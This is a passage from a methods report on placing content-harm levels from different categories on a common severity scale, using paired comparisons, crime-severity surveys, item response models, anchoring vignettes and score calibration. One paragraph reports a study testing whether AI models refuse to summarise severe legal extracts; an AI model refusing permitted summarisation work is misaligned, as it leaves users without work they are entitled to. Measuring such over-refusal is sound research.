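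Some of the gap may come from the images, because monotonic precision area depends on how many images in a category the experts called unsafe, much as kappa depends on how common a harm is. Weighted recall area doesn't have this problem, and it was also highest for sexual content, at 0.62 to 0.69, against 0.50 to 0.55 for violence and 0.46 to 0.54 for bias. The advantage for sexual content is therefore probably real, but the smaller gap between violence and bias is less certain. Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed, so results might be better in every category with ordinary content.

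A low result doesn't mean that a group rates badly, since its members may disagree with the guidelines. Mishra and colleagues attribute the low results for bias to the difficulty of judging it objectively. When they repeated the overall analysis with the other groups' ratings in place of the experts' labels, the groups with the lowest monotonic precision area changed from the Latinx and East Asian groups to the Black groups. The researchers warn against using the measures to exclude groups of raters.

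### Why perfect agreement would not be enough

Low agreement in a category makes its levels unreliable. If raters can't agree on which harassment is "medium", the builder has no stable level to match with "medium" dangerous content and should revise the anchors before going further.

High agreement within each category doesn't show that the levels match across categories. The invented cut points from the start of this report put all "medium" dangerous content above all "medium" harassment. Two raters who apply them without error will agree on every item, so kappa and alpha are both 1 in each category. Both coefficients compare ratings of the same item, so they can't reveal a difference between items in separate categories. To find that difference, someone has to compare a harassment item directly with a dangerous content item, or place both on a common scale.

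## Place harms from different categories on one scale

A builder can compare a harassment item with a dangerous content item by showing raters both and asking which is worse. Each answer ranks only that pair, but a statistical model can use many answers to place items on a common scale. Alternatively, raters can give each item any number they choose to show how bad it is. Psychologists and criminologists have long used both methods to compare crimes, and the problems they met also apply to content.

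### Thurstone's 19 offences

An early example is *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Thurstone gave 266 University of Chicago students all 171 possible pairs of 19 offences, including libel, arson, forgery and homicide. The students underlined the more serious offence in each pair, and had to guess if they thought the two were equally serious.

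Suppose 90% of people consider crime A worse than crime B, while only 55% consider B worse than crime C. Thurstone reasoned that A and B are then further apart in seriousness than B and C. To turn percentages into distances, Thurstone assumed that the apparent seriousness of an offence varies from one judgement to the next in a normal curve. The share of judgements in which offence k seems worse than offence a is then

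Φ((k − a) / √(σₖ² + σₐ²)),

where k and a are the offences' positions on the scale, σₖ and σₐ are the spreads of their curves, and Φ is again the share of a standard normal curve below a given value.

Seduction, an offence at the time, had a position of 2.27 with a spread of 0.44, and forgery had a position of 1.56 with a spread of 0.61. The formula predicts that 83% of students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. Some other predictions were off by as much as 9 percentage points, but the formula reproduced the 171 percentages fairly well from 19 positions and 19 spreads. This is evidence that the students judged the offences on something like a single scale.

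All four sexual offences ranked above every property offence on the scale. Rape also ranked above homicide, although 56% of students judged homicide worse when comparing the two directly. In a group this size, that majority is barely distinguishable from an even split, and Thurstone thought unreliable data might explain the mismatch.

Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 college students about 70 years later. The new positions had a correlation of 0.51 with the 1927 positions, which means the old positions account for only about a quarter of the variation in the new ones. Stone nonetheless considered the two sets remarkably similar. Homicide was now at the top, and bootlegging and seduction had dropped. A builder who matches categories this way should expect to repeat the exercise as people's judgments change.

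### A worked example with the Bradley-Terry model

Many recent studies use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and resembles Thurstone's but replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. *MemeArena* (2025), for example, uses it to rank AI models by how well they analyse harmful memes. If θᵢ and θⱼ are the positions of two items, the probability that a rater judges i worse than j is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

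so the gap between the items is θᵢ − θⱼ = ln(p / (1 − p)). Software finds the positions that make the observed answers most probable.

In an invented example, raters compare a typical medium dangerous content item with a typical medium harassment item 100 times and judge the dangerous content worse 80 times. The gap between the two items on the scale is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. The raters then compare the same dangerous content item with a high harassment item 100 times and judge each worse 50 times, so the gap is 0. Medium dangerous content therefore sits level with high harassment on the scale and above medium harassment.

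These two results also imply how high harassment should compare with medium harassment. If high harassment has the same position as medium dangerous content, it should be 1.39 above medium harassment, and raters should judge it worse about 80% of the time. The builder can check this with another 100 comparisons. If raters judge high harassment worse in 78 or 83 of them, that would support a single scale.

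Now suppose the result is 95. The gap between the two harassment levels is then ln(95/5) = 2.94, about twice the gap implied by their comparisons with dangerous content. If the comparisons are independent, chance would produce a mismatch this large less than 1% of the time. Software will still return a scale, but the best fit predicts 86, 56 and 89 where the raters gave 80, 50 and 95. A builder who looks only at the positions on the scale won't notice the mismatch.

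One possible explanation is that raters find it easy to compare two harassment posts and hard to compare a post with a set of instructions, so their answers across categories are noisier. Thurstone's version of the model can allow for this, and it fits all three results exactly if the spread in apparent severity is about 2.6 times as large for dangerous content as for harassment. But raters should then also disagree a lot when they compare two dangerous content items of similar severity. If they don't, the builder has good reason to doubt that one scale fits both categories.

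The gaps need careful interpretation even when the model fits, because they measure how consistently raters tell two items apart. Almost everyone would say that two months and a day of abuse is worse than two months of the same abuse, so the model would put those two cases far apart, although one day adds little harm. In *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, Adams and Messick quote Stevens's complaint that using variability to set the units is "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". The order of the items and the near-ties matter most for matching levels, and these depend less on the units.

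### Which pairs to compare

Some of the pairs have to contain harms from two different categories, because ranking each category separately doesn't show how harms in one compare with harms in the other. *HarmProfile* (2026) describes comparisons within a category, in which GPT-4o-mini judges which of two chatbot answers is more harmful. The judge looks for "actionable dangerous information", a criterion that would make little sense for an insult.

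The most useful pairs are close in severity. If every rater judges instructions for a massacre worse than a mild insult, the model can rank the two but can't estimate the distance between them, because ln(100/0) is infinite. *Scaling the Perception of Crime Severity Using Thurstone's Method of Paired Comparisons* (Trynes, 1993) compared ten crimes, from murder to cannabis possession. Raters agreed unanimously or nearly so on so many pairs that the analysis needed a special method for incomplete data.

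Raters should also compare specific items rather than category names. In a second experiment, Trynes described milder and more serious versions of each crime in a sentence or two, varying the physical or financial harm to the victim. Each crime's position on the scale changed with the harm described. A rater's answer to "Is harassment worse than dangerous content?" therefore depends on which example of harassment they have in mind.

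With four categories, three levels and ten items at each level, a builder has 120 items and 7,140 possible pairs. If each item appears in 12 pairs, raters can connect all the items with 720 comparisons, provided that many of the comparisons cross categories. Having several items per level is important because a single odd item could otherwise determine where the whole level is placed.

### Comparisons by model judges

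A language model can make thousands of comparisons cheaply and spare people from reading the material. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) describes a severity ranking of about 648 legal extracts covering several kinds of harm. Judges chose the more severe of two extracts or declared a tie, making roughly 12 comparisons per extract. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices, then tested whether AI models would refuse to summarise the 100 most severe extracts.

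Independent subsets of judges produced rankings with a Kendall correlation of about 0.73, which means they put roughly 86% of pairs in the same order. That is good agreement, but the judges used a rubric that gave most weight to explicit and graphic detail, then to physical violence and sexual content. A graphic account of one assault could therefore rank above a dry account of a fraud that ruined thousands of people. That rubric suits a test of refusals, but a builder who wants to compare harm to victims would need a different one, and might get a different order from the same judges.

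Agreement among model judges is also weak evidence that people would agree with them. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), students and several large models ranked the outputs of three smaller models for 984 prompts. The large models' rankings resembled one another more than they resembled the students', even though the models came from different companies. The students also found more outputs harmful than the models did. These judges are now old, and newer ones may be closer to human opinion, but a builder should still have people repeat a sample of the comparisons, especially those that cross categories.

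### Let raters choose the numbers

In magnitude estimation, raters see a reference item with a fixed number and rate other items in proportion. If the reference is 10, an item that seems twice as bad gets 20. Stevens developed the method in the 1950s to measure sensations, and Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang applied it to delinquency in 1964. They wrote 141 short descriptions of offences and had police officers, juvenile court judges and students rate them. Comparing every pair instead would have taken 9,870 judgements per person. They built their main index from 21 of the offences.

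The US Bureau of Justice Statistics published a much larger study in 1985, *The National Survey of Crime Severity*. In 1977, 60,000 adults each rated 25 crimes against the theft of a parked bicycle, which was assigned a score of 10. Twelve versions of the questionnaire together covered 204 crimes. The researchers then rescaled the ratings relative to the theft of one dollar, so the published scores are on a different scale from the one respondents used.

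| Offence | Score |
|---|---|
| A bomb in a public building kills 20 people | 72.1 |
| A bomb in a public building kills one person | 43.9 |
| A factory knowingly pollutes a city's water and 20 people die | 39.1 |
| Running a narcotics ring | 33.8 |
| A factory knowingly pollutes a city's water and one person dies | 19.9 |
| A legislator takes a $10,000 bribe | 16.9 |
| Stealing $10,000 worth of property from outside a building | 10.9 |
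| Threatening to seriously injure someone | 9.3 |
| Beating someone, who is hurt but needs no treatment | 7.3 |
| Refusing to hire someone because of race | 6.4 |
| Making an obscene phone call | 1.9 |
| Playing truant from school | 0.2 |

*Selected scores from the Bureau of Justice Statistics.*

Different kinds of crime overlap in severity here, with a large theft ranking above a minor beating. Vei and colleagues suggest that annotators may reliably rank financial loss below bodily harm, but ranking whole categories this way would hide the overlap.

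According to the bureau, a crime that scores 20 is twice as serious to the public as one that scores 10. But the scores don't rise in proportion to deaths. A bombing that kills 20 people scores only 1.6 times as much as a bombing that kills one, and pollution that kills 20 scores about twice as much as pollution that kills one. Adding scores would therefore make two bombings with one death each (87.8) worse than one bombing with 20 deaths (72.1). People may rate the type of crime as well as its outcome, or lose their sense of proportion with large numbers.

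The bureau's review of earlier research includes evidence for and against adding severity scores. When Pease, Ireson and Thorpe asked 286 people about two offences of the same type, only 31.8% considered them exactly twice as serious as one, and 48.2% considered them less serious than that. Wellford and Wiatrowski had 118 students rate complex crimes as a whole, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the sums of ratings for the crimes' components. Adding scores may work reasonably well for a robbery with an injury and fail for repeated or mass harm.

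People also agree less about the seriousness of crimes than group averages suggest. Rossi and colleagues (1974) had 200 Baltimore residents rate 140 crimes. The average ratings of Black and white residents had a correlation of 0.89, and those of men and women 0.94. But individual residents' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.54 with the overall average. These correlations ranged from −0.78 to 0.86, so at least one resident came close to reversing the usual order.

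### Fines for harmful posts

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, applied free numbers to social media. They surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam about 66 types of harmful content. Each participant saw examples of a random 33 types, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects, and answered three questions about each:

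- How much would you fine the person who posted it?
- How much should Facebook spend to remove it immediately, ahead of other content?
- How upsetting is it, on a five-point scale?

The researchers averaged the fine and the spending to get a severity value, then ranked the types within each country. Severity rose roughly exponentially with rank, following y = Ae^(kx), where x is the rank, from 1 for the mildest type to 66 for the worst. The growth rate k ranged from 0.015 in India, where severity doubled about every 46 ranks, to 0.031 in Vietnam, where it doubled about every 22. But the answers on the five-point scale rose almost in a straight line.

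In the United States, child exploitation imagery was the most severe type and "engagement abuse", mostly clickbait, was the least severe. The severity value for child exploitation imagery was almost 15 times as high, but its average upset rating was only 1.88 times as high (4.68 versus 2.48). Jiang and colleagues conclude that the five-point scale hides how much worse the worst content is. This is plausible, since raters can't choose anything above "extremely upsetting". If so, equally spaced numbers for low, medium and high would also understate the top level.

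The factor of 15 is less reliable than it looks. One participant proposed a fine of $10¹⁷, so the researchers capped the highest 5% of answers. Then, to make currencies and people comparable, they rescaled each person's answers to run from 0 to 550,000. This changes the ratios between answers unless the person's lowest answer was zero. For example, fines of $100, $200 and $1,000 become 0, 61,111 and 550,000, so the largest is now nine times the middle one instead of five. The rescaled numbers therefore can't show how many cases of spam equal one case of child exploitation imagery, although the researchers suggest using such values that way. Rescaling also removes any difference between someone who finds everything serious and someone who finds everything trivial.

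The rankings varied a great deal between countries.

| Kind of content | All participants | Country that ranked it worst | Country that ranked it mildest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to vulnerable groups | 10 | United States, 5.5 | Egypt, 18.5 |
| Financial harm | 15.5 | Vietnam, 15 | Egypt, 22 |
| Mass-scale harm | 23 | Egypt, 15 | Turkey, 42 |
| Self-harm | 28.5 | Indonesia, 23.5 | Vietnam, 40.5 |
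| Violence | 31 | United States, 23 | Philippines, 46 |
| Regulated goods | 31.5 | Vietnam, 23 | Egypt, 48.5 |
| Sexual content | 36 | Egypt, 21.5 | Vietnam, 43.5 |
| Other harm to people or property | 43 | Vietnam, 32 | United States, 46.5 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 60.5 | Indonesia and Vietnam, 56.5 | Egypt and Turkey, 61.5 |

*Median rank of the types of content in each group, where 1 is the most severe and 66 the least, from Jiang and colleagues.*

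Violence ranked well above sexual content in the United States but below it in Egypt. A filter that used American ratings to match "medium" violence to "medium" sexual content would probably be wrong for Egyptian users. The differences for single types of content were even larger. Sexualised content about minors and depictions of self-injury each differed by 45 places in rank between the two countries furthest apart.

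Countries agreed most about the worst and mildest types of harm and least about those in between. This is partly an effect of averaging, since a type that some countries rank near the top and others near the bottom averages out near the middle. The pattern still suggests that "medium" is the hardest level to match across countries. Jiang and colleagues also warn against treating users' opinions as the standard for policy, because people may not know about less obvious harms, such as those from selling prescription drugs.

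### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury, is probably the largest attempt to put unlike harms on one scale. It assigns every health problem, from deafness to depression, a weight between 0 for full health and 1 for a loss equivalent to death. For the 2010 edition, researchers surveyed about 30,000 people in five countries and online. They described two people with different health problems and asked which was healthier, then used a statistical model to rank 220 health states from the answers.

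Paired comparisons have no natural zero, so the researchers also asked some participants whether a programme that prevents a given number of deaths does more good than one that prevents a larger number of illnesses. They used the answers to fix the positions between 0 and 1. A builder could similarly include harmless items or ask how many people would have to suffer a lesser harm for it to be as bad as a greater one.

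Critics object that being less healthy is not the same as being worse off. A blind person, for example, may be perfectly healthy and still face serious disadvantages. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 in earlier editions to about 0.2 in 2010, when the study's method changed. Other critics point out that most participants had to imagine conditions from a short description, and some reject weighting disabled people's lives at all. For content, too, asking "Which is more harmful?" could produce a different scale from asking "Which would you rather not have happen to you?"

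### Check whether there is a scale to find

Raters who have to choose will produce a ranking even if they think the question makes no sense. This can happen even when their averaged answers fit a scaling model well. Borg (1988, *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*) had 80 students compare all pairs of 10 crimes, and the averaged answers fitted Thurstone's model excellently. But 69% of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups of students who divided the crimes into sets that were incomparable in seriousness. Borg concluded that the scale describes a population and not the individuals in it.

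Thurstone had already called the pooling of different people "a weak point in the argument". For example, the invented result of 80 out of 100 could mean that each rater was unsure and had an 80% chance of choosing the dangerous content, or that 80 raters were certain it was worse and 20 were certain it wasn't. The gap is 1.39 either way, but in the second case it measures how many people hold each opinion. To tell these cases apart, the builder can ask the same raters again a few weeks later. Unsure raters would repeat their answer about 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and certain raters would nearly always repeat it.

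**Ties.** Raters should be able to answer "about equal", "can't compare" or "neither is harmful", because these mean different things. The system in *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) needed the last option because comparisons between harmless posts would otherwise have raised their harm scores and unfairly pushed some of them down users' feeds. To check a tie, the builder can make one item slightly worse and ask again, as in the small-improvement argument. If raters still can't choose, they may be overlooking a small difference, or the two harms may have no exact order.

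Gorsuch (1938), in *A Scale of Seriousness of Crimes*, sent a paired-comparison questionnaire to 158 professionals. Only 80 completed it, including 14 of the 19 psychologists but 3 of the 18 members of the judiciary. Another 13 wrote to explain why they couldn't answer, and many felt unable or unwilling to compare crimes in the abstract. Gorsuch replied that people who assess criminal records have to make such judgements anyway, usually with no more detail. That is a fair reason to ask the question, but the scale leaves out everyone who rejected it. Anyone building a harm scale should report how often raters refuse to compare two harms, with separate figures for pairs within a category and pairs across categories.

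A rater's choices are circular if they judge A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, which leaves no consistent order for the three. Ten items form 120 groups of three. At most 40 of these can be circular, so a rater with 4 circular groups has a consistency of 1 − 4/40 = 0.90. Random choices would make about 30 groups circular. If groups that mix categories are circular much more often than groups within a category whose harms are equally close in severity, the comparisons across categories are the likely problem.

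Pooled answers can also be circular even when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three items, from worst to mildest, as harassment, instructions, sexual content. Another third rank them as instructions, sexual content, harassment, and the rest as sexual content, harassment, instructions. Two-thirds then judge harassment worse than instructions, two-thirds judge instructions worse than sexual content, and two-thirds judge sexual content worse than harassment. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three items the same position, although no rater thinks any two are equal.

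The builder should fit the scale separately for each large group of raters, such as those in each country, and check whether the same levels match across categories in every group. If raters in one country judge "medium" dangerous content to be as harmful as "high" harassment, while raters in another judge it to be only as harmful as "low" harassment, an average would describe neither country. The builder would then have to use separate scales or decide whose judgement counts.

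If the data pass these checks, the builder can redraw the levels so that items at the same position get the same label. In the worked example, dangerous content that was "medium" becomes "high", and some milder items become "medium". If only some comparisons pass, the builder can keep those, such as "high" dangerous content being worse than "low" harassment in every group, and leave the rest unranked.

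## Test whether raters use the levels alike in every category

Raters may not follow the new levels after the builder redraws them on a common scale. For example, they may keep calling certain instructions "medium" when the builder has moved them to "high". Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and questionnaires, has methods for checking whether a grade means the same thing in two settings. These methods also work for harm categories, but they need some information that ordinary ratings don't contain.

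### The graded response model

The graded response model is a version of the earlier model of underlying severity and cut points, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

P(rating at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

Here θ is the severity of the text, b_k is the cut point where level k begins, and a is how sharply the ratings change with severity. A text at the cut point has a 50% chance of being rated level k or higher. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to AI judges, with θ as the quality of whatever the judge is rating.

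Suppose a harassment post and a set of dangerous instructions both have severity θ = 1, and a = 2 in both categories. "Medium" begins at 0.5 for harassment and at 1.5 for dangerous content (all invented numbers). The chances of a rating of at least "medium" are then:

- **Harassment:** 1 / (1 + exp(−2(1 − 0.5))) = 1 / (1 + e^−1) = 73%
- **Dangerous content:** 1 / (1 + exp(−2(1 − 1.5))) = 1 / (1 + e^1) = 27%

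The two texts are equally severe, but raters are almost three times as likely to call the harassment "medium" or worse.

Raters can use the levels differently even when the cut points are equal, if a differs between categories. Say the cut point for "medium" is 0.5 in both categories, but a is 2 for harassment and 1 for dangerous content. A text at severity 1 is then rated "medium" or higher 73% of the time as harassment and 62% as dangerous content. At severity 0 the order reverses, with 27% for harassment and 38% for dangerous content.

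### Invariance and differential item functioning

A test has measurement invariance if people with the same ability have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. A question that fails this condition has what psychometricians call differential item functioning, or DIF. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews the methods for finding it.

For harm levels, the texts correspond to the test takers, the harm categories to the groups, and the raters to the test questions. A rater is invariant if equally severe texts have the same chance of getting a given level from that rater, whatever their category.

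Suppose raters give "high" to 40% of dangerous content and 10% of harassment. The dangerous content may be more severe, or raters may be readier to call it "high" than equally severe harassment. Wallin and Huang stress that only the second explanation is differential item functioning (DIF). To tell the two apart, the builder has to match texts from both categories on severity and then compare their ratings.

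DIF can take several forms. All the cut points in one category may be higher by the same amount, which suggests that its anchors are too demanding throughout. One cut point may differ while the others match, so that "medium" is comparable across categories but "high" is not. Or the parameter a may differ, as in the second example above.

### Why ratings alone can't reveal the offset

Matching texts on severity requires a common scale, and ratings made within each category don't supply one. To see why, add a constant c to the severity of every dangerous content text and to every cut point for dangerous content:

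(θ + c) − (b_k + c) = θ − b_k

Adding the same constant c to the severities and cut points in one category leaves every predicted rating unchanged, because the model uses only the difference between severity and cut point. In the worked example, c = −1 lowers the "medium" cut point for dangerous content from 1.5 to 0.5, the same as for harassment, and lowers the severity of the instructions from 1 to 0. Their chance of reaching "medium" is still 27%. Either the raters are lenient towards dangerous content or the instructions are milder than the post, and collecting more ratings cannot show which.

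The convention of starting "low" at 0 in every category hides this problem. So does the common assumption, which Choi and colleagues make, that θ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A builder who fits each category separately on that assumption treats the categories as equally severe on average before anyone has compared them.

Having the same people rate both categories doesn't help, because the builder would have to assume that each person uses the same cut points for both, which is the assumption under test. The ratings do show whether raters differ from one another in how they treat the two categories. Wallin and Huang give a numerical example that can be applied to five raters. Three use the same cut points for both categories, and the other two set theirs 0.6 and 0.8 lower for dangerous content. If the builder wrongly takes the fifth rater to be the consistent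 one, the first three seem to have raised their cut points by 0.8 and the fourth by 0.2, and all the dangerous content seems 0.8 more severe. This account fits the ratings as well as the correct one.

Some methods resolve this by assuming that most of the shifts are zero, which gives the right answer here because three of the five raters didn't shift. This assumption is risky for harm levels because every rater reads the same anchors. If the anchors for dangerous content are too demanding, everyone's cut points will probably move up together.

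Researchers usually separate differences between raters from differences in content by having every rater grade the same content. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, did this with five safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and automated scorer. They collected answers from 13 AI models and ran all five scorers on every answer. On the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer marked 97% of answers unsafe, while the others marked between 12% and 45% unsafe. The answers were identical, so the scorers must have applied different standards. Researchers can't compare harm categories this way, because turning a harassment post into a set of instructions would change the text being rated.

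The builder therefore needs a link from outside the ratings, and there are three main kinds:

- **Cross-category comparisons.** Paired comparisons like those in the previous section put texts from both categories on one scale, which fixes c.
- **Shared anchors.** Some texts belong to both categories, such as a post that names a woman and explains how to sabotage her car. If raters grade its total harm once under each category, any consistent difference comes from the cut points. This fails if they consider only the insult in one case and only the instructions in the other.
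- **An outside criterion.** Follow-up interviews might show how much victims of each kind of harm lost, for example. The criterion has to measure the basis of comparison that the builder chose, and it must be equally accurate for both categories.

### Many-facet Rasch measurement

Many-facet Rasch measurement is a related model that gives each rater a separate term. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used it to build a continuous scale that runs from supportive comments to calls for genocide:

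ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

The left side compares a rater's chance of choosing answer k with the chance of choosing the answer just below it. The severity of the comment is θ, the difficulty of the survey question is δ, the rater's reluctance to give high ratings is α, and τ_k is the extra difficulty of reaching answer k. (The Rasch literature calls α the rater's "severity", which would be confusing here.)

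In 2019, 11,143 annotators rated a total of 50,070 comments, answering ten questions about each comment they saw, such as whether it was insulting or dehumanising. Each annotator got 20 ordinary comments and 6 from a shared reference set. The batches overlapped enough to link every annotator to every other, directly or through other annotators, so a statistical model could compare two people who had never rated the same comment. The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six bands of hatefulness.

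Kennedy and colleagues point out that raters don't have to agree under this model. A reluctant rater and a ready one are expected to give the same comment different answers, and the model can correct for that as long as each is consistent. It is therefore useful to a builder whose raters agree on the order of the comments but not on their levels.

However, the chain connects raters, not harm categories. A builder could add a category term to the equation, but each text normally belongs to only one category. Raising that term and the severity of every text in the category by the same amount would leave all the ratings unchanged, so the ratings still cannot determine the offset.

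In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied Kennedy's questions and scale to nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They fixed the comments' scores at the values from human ratings, then estimated each model's reluctance to give high ratings. All nine models were less reluctant than the median human.

They also tested whether the models treated comments differently depending on the group under attack, which is similar to what a builder needs to know about harm categories. Of 126 combinations of model and target group, 82 showed a statistically significant shift. All nine models gave high ratings more readily to comments about Muslims than the human scale predicted, and most gave them less readily to comments about gay people. These shifts are relative to human raters, so if the humans were too lenient about attacks on one group, a model with the right standard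 would appear biased.

In the same study, the models agreed fairly well on the question about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76), but that agreement hid a further problem. A higher answer did not always require a more violent comment, so the five answers didn't work as five levels.

Other recent studies find large but mostly systematic differences between raters. In *VetScore* (2026), annotators rated the potential harm of claims in answers to veterinary questions. Their cut points differed substantially, apparently because they used the scale differently and not out of carelessness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that AI judges of school essays ranged from 30 points above the human standard to 189 below it on a 1,000-point scale. The statistics people normally use to choose a judge barely showed this, since the correlations all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. The gap also varied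 with essay quality, so adding a fixed number of points to a strict judge's grades would not fully correct them.

It may also be unsafe to test a judge in one harm category and trust it in the rest. Khan and Hadfield-Menell checked whether benchmarks ranked the 13 AI models in the same order. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud, but 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 for privacy. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, since two benchmarks can use the same category name for different things.

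### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of a fixed case that everyone rates alongside whatever is being studied. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say, even though Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office.

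Respondents also rated several invented people, including Moses, who has no clean drinking water, can't vote and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with their ratings of the invented people, the result reversed and the Mexicans had more say.

For harm levels, the builder can write a mild and a severe vignette in each category. Suppose one rater gives these scores from 0 to 10.

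| | Harassment | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| Mild vignette | 3 | 1 |
| Severe vignette | 7 | 5 |
| New text | 6 | 5 |
| Place of the new text | Between the vignettes | Level with the severe vignette |

*Invented scores.*

The harassment is worse by raw score, but the dangerous content is worse relative to the vignettes. This correction uses only the order of the scores, so the steps between them don't need to be equal.

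The method makes two assumptions. **Response consistency** means that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for the real cases. **Vignette equivalence** means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same amount of the thing being measured. Comparing harm categories also requires that the two mild vignettes be equally severe, and likewise the two severe ones. The ratings can't establish this, so the builder has to match the vignettes first by comparing them across categories. Unmatched vignettes correct for differences between raters within a category, but not for the offset between categories.

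The assumptions often fail in health surveys, where researchers have used vignettes most. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions with older adults in eight countries in Africa and Asia and found that neither held between countries. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* notes that more detail helps people understand a vignette in the same way, but also makes the person in it less like the respondent, who may then judge that person by a different standard. According to *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, vignettes about specific diseases are more likely to break the assumptions than general ones. Harm scales may have a similar problem, because they need vignettes specific to each category.

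Response consistency should be easier to achieve with harmful content, since raters aren't judging themselves. They may still take more care over a text that looks like a test, so the vignettes should look like ordinary content and appear at random points in the batch.

### The objection to a single scale

Both remedies place every rater's judgements on one scale of severity. Mishra and colleagues, whose measures of responsiveness avoid this step, object that such models reduce "pluralistic variations to misfit or residual error". For instance, a rater whose friends have been attacked at home may consider publishing someone's address far more harmful than other raters do. The model would treat that rater's scores as noise, although they could reflect knowledge that the others lack.

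Defenders of Rasch measurement can reply that misfit is visible and testable. Sachdeva and Boudol argue that misfit is information about the raters, the questions or the concept, and that nobody should adjust the model to hide it. The builder can look for raters whose answers depart from the model's predictions, add a term for each combination of rater and category, or fit the model separately to each large group of raters.

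The reply is a good one if people follow it in practice. But Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics, along with other signs of quality, to remove raters. Such a filter can remove thoughtful dissenters as well as careless raters. Repeating some texts, as with the paired comparisons, helps to tell the two apart.

Misfit also can't reveal the offset between categories, because the model fits equally well with or without it. A good fit is therefore no evidence that "medium" means the same thing in each category.

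### A minimal study

For two categories, a builder could proceed as follows.

1. **Choose link texts.** Take 40 texts from each category, with several near each expected cut point, and place all 80 on one scale by paired comparisons, many of them across categories. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling AI judges' scores was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. That result comes from other material, so 40 is only a starting point.
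2. **Collect ratings.** Recruit a dozen or more raters from the same pool as the people who made the comparisons. Have each of them grade all 80 texts, in random order and with the categories mixed.
3. **Estimate the cut points.** Fix the severities at the positions from step 1, then estimate a and the cut points for each category, with a term for each rater's reluctance.
4. **Measure the gap.** For equally severe texts, calculate how much the chance of reaching each level differs between the categories, and take the largest difference. Repeat the whole analysis on random resamples of the comparisons, raters and texts to get an interval.

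The builder should decide beforehand how large a gap is acceptable. As Wallin and Huang explain, a statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. A limit of 10 percentage points, for example, allows the cut points to differ by about 0.2 when a = 2.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The whole interval is within the limit at every level | Raters use the levels alike in these two categories | Keep the shared levels |
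| All cut points differ by about the same amount | One category's anchors are too strict or too lenient throughout | Rewrite its anchors, or convert its levels |
| Only one cut point differs | One level has a poor anchor | Rewrite that anchor, and compare only the other levels for now |
| The cut points match but a differs | Raters distinguish severity less well in one category | Improve that category's anchors or training |
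| Some raters shift between categories and others don't | Raters understand the anchors differently, or disagree about the harms | Interview them, and analyse the groups separately |
| The answer depends on which link texts are used | The categories may not share a stable scale | Don't claim a match |
| The interval extends beyond the limit on either side | The study is too small | Add raters and link texts |

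A result counts as a match only if the interval lies inside the limit. A finding of "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a very small study would nearly always produce it.

In the worked example, the gap is 73 − 27 = 46 percentage points. If the interval ran from 35 to 55 (also invented), the levels would clearly fail. The builder would replace the mildest "medium" anchor for dangerous content with a milder one, then repeat the study with new link texts, because the raters may remember the old ones.

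## Calibrate the scores and set the thresholds

Raters can't read everything on a large service, so a classifier usually screens it. The classifier gives each item a score, often between 0 and 1, and the system blocks those at or above a threshold. Even if raters use the levels the same way in every category, a score of 0.7 may mean something different for harassment than for dangerous content. A mistake can also have far worse consequences in one category than in the other.

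### What a score of 0.7 should mean

A score is calibrated if it matches observed frequency, so that about 70% of items scored 0.7 are violations. The builder decides what counts as a violation, for example any item that raters would call "medium" or worse. The usual summary of how far scores miss this standard is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts N items into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of violations:

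ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |v_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, v_b is the share of them that are violations, and s_b is their average score. An ECE of 0 is perfect, and an ECE of 0.10 means the scores are off by 10 percentage points on average.

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 harassment items and 1,000 dangerous content items the same score of 0.7.

| | Items scored 0.7 | Violations | Share | ECE |
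|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.20 |
| Dangerous content | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 0.20 |
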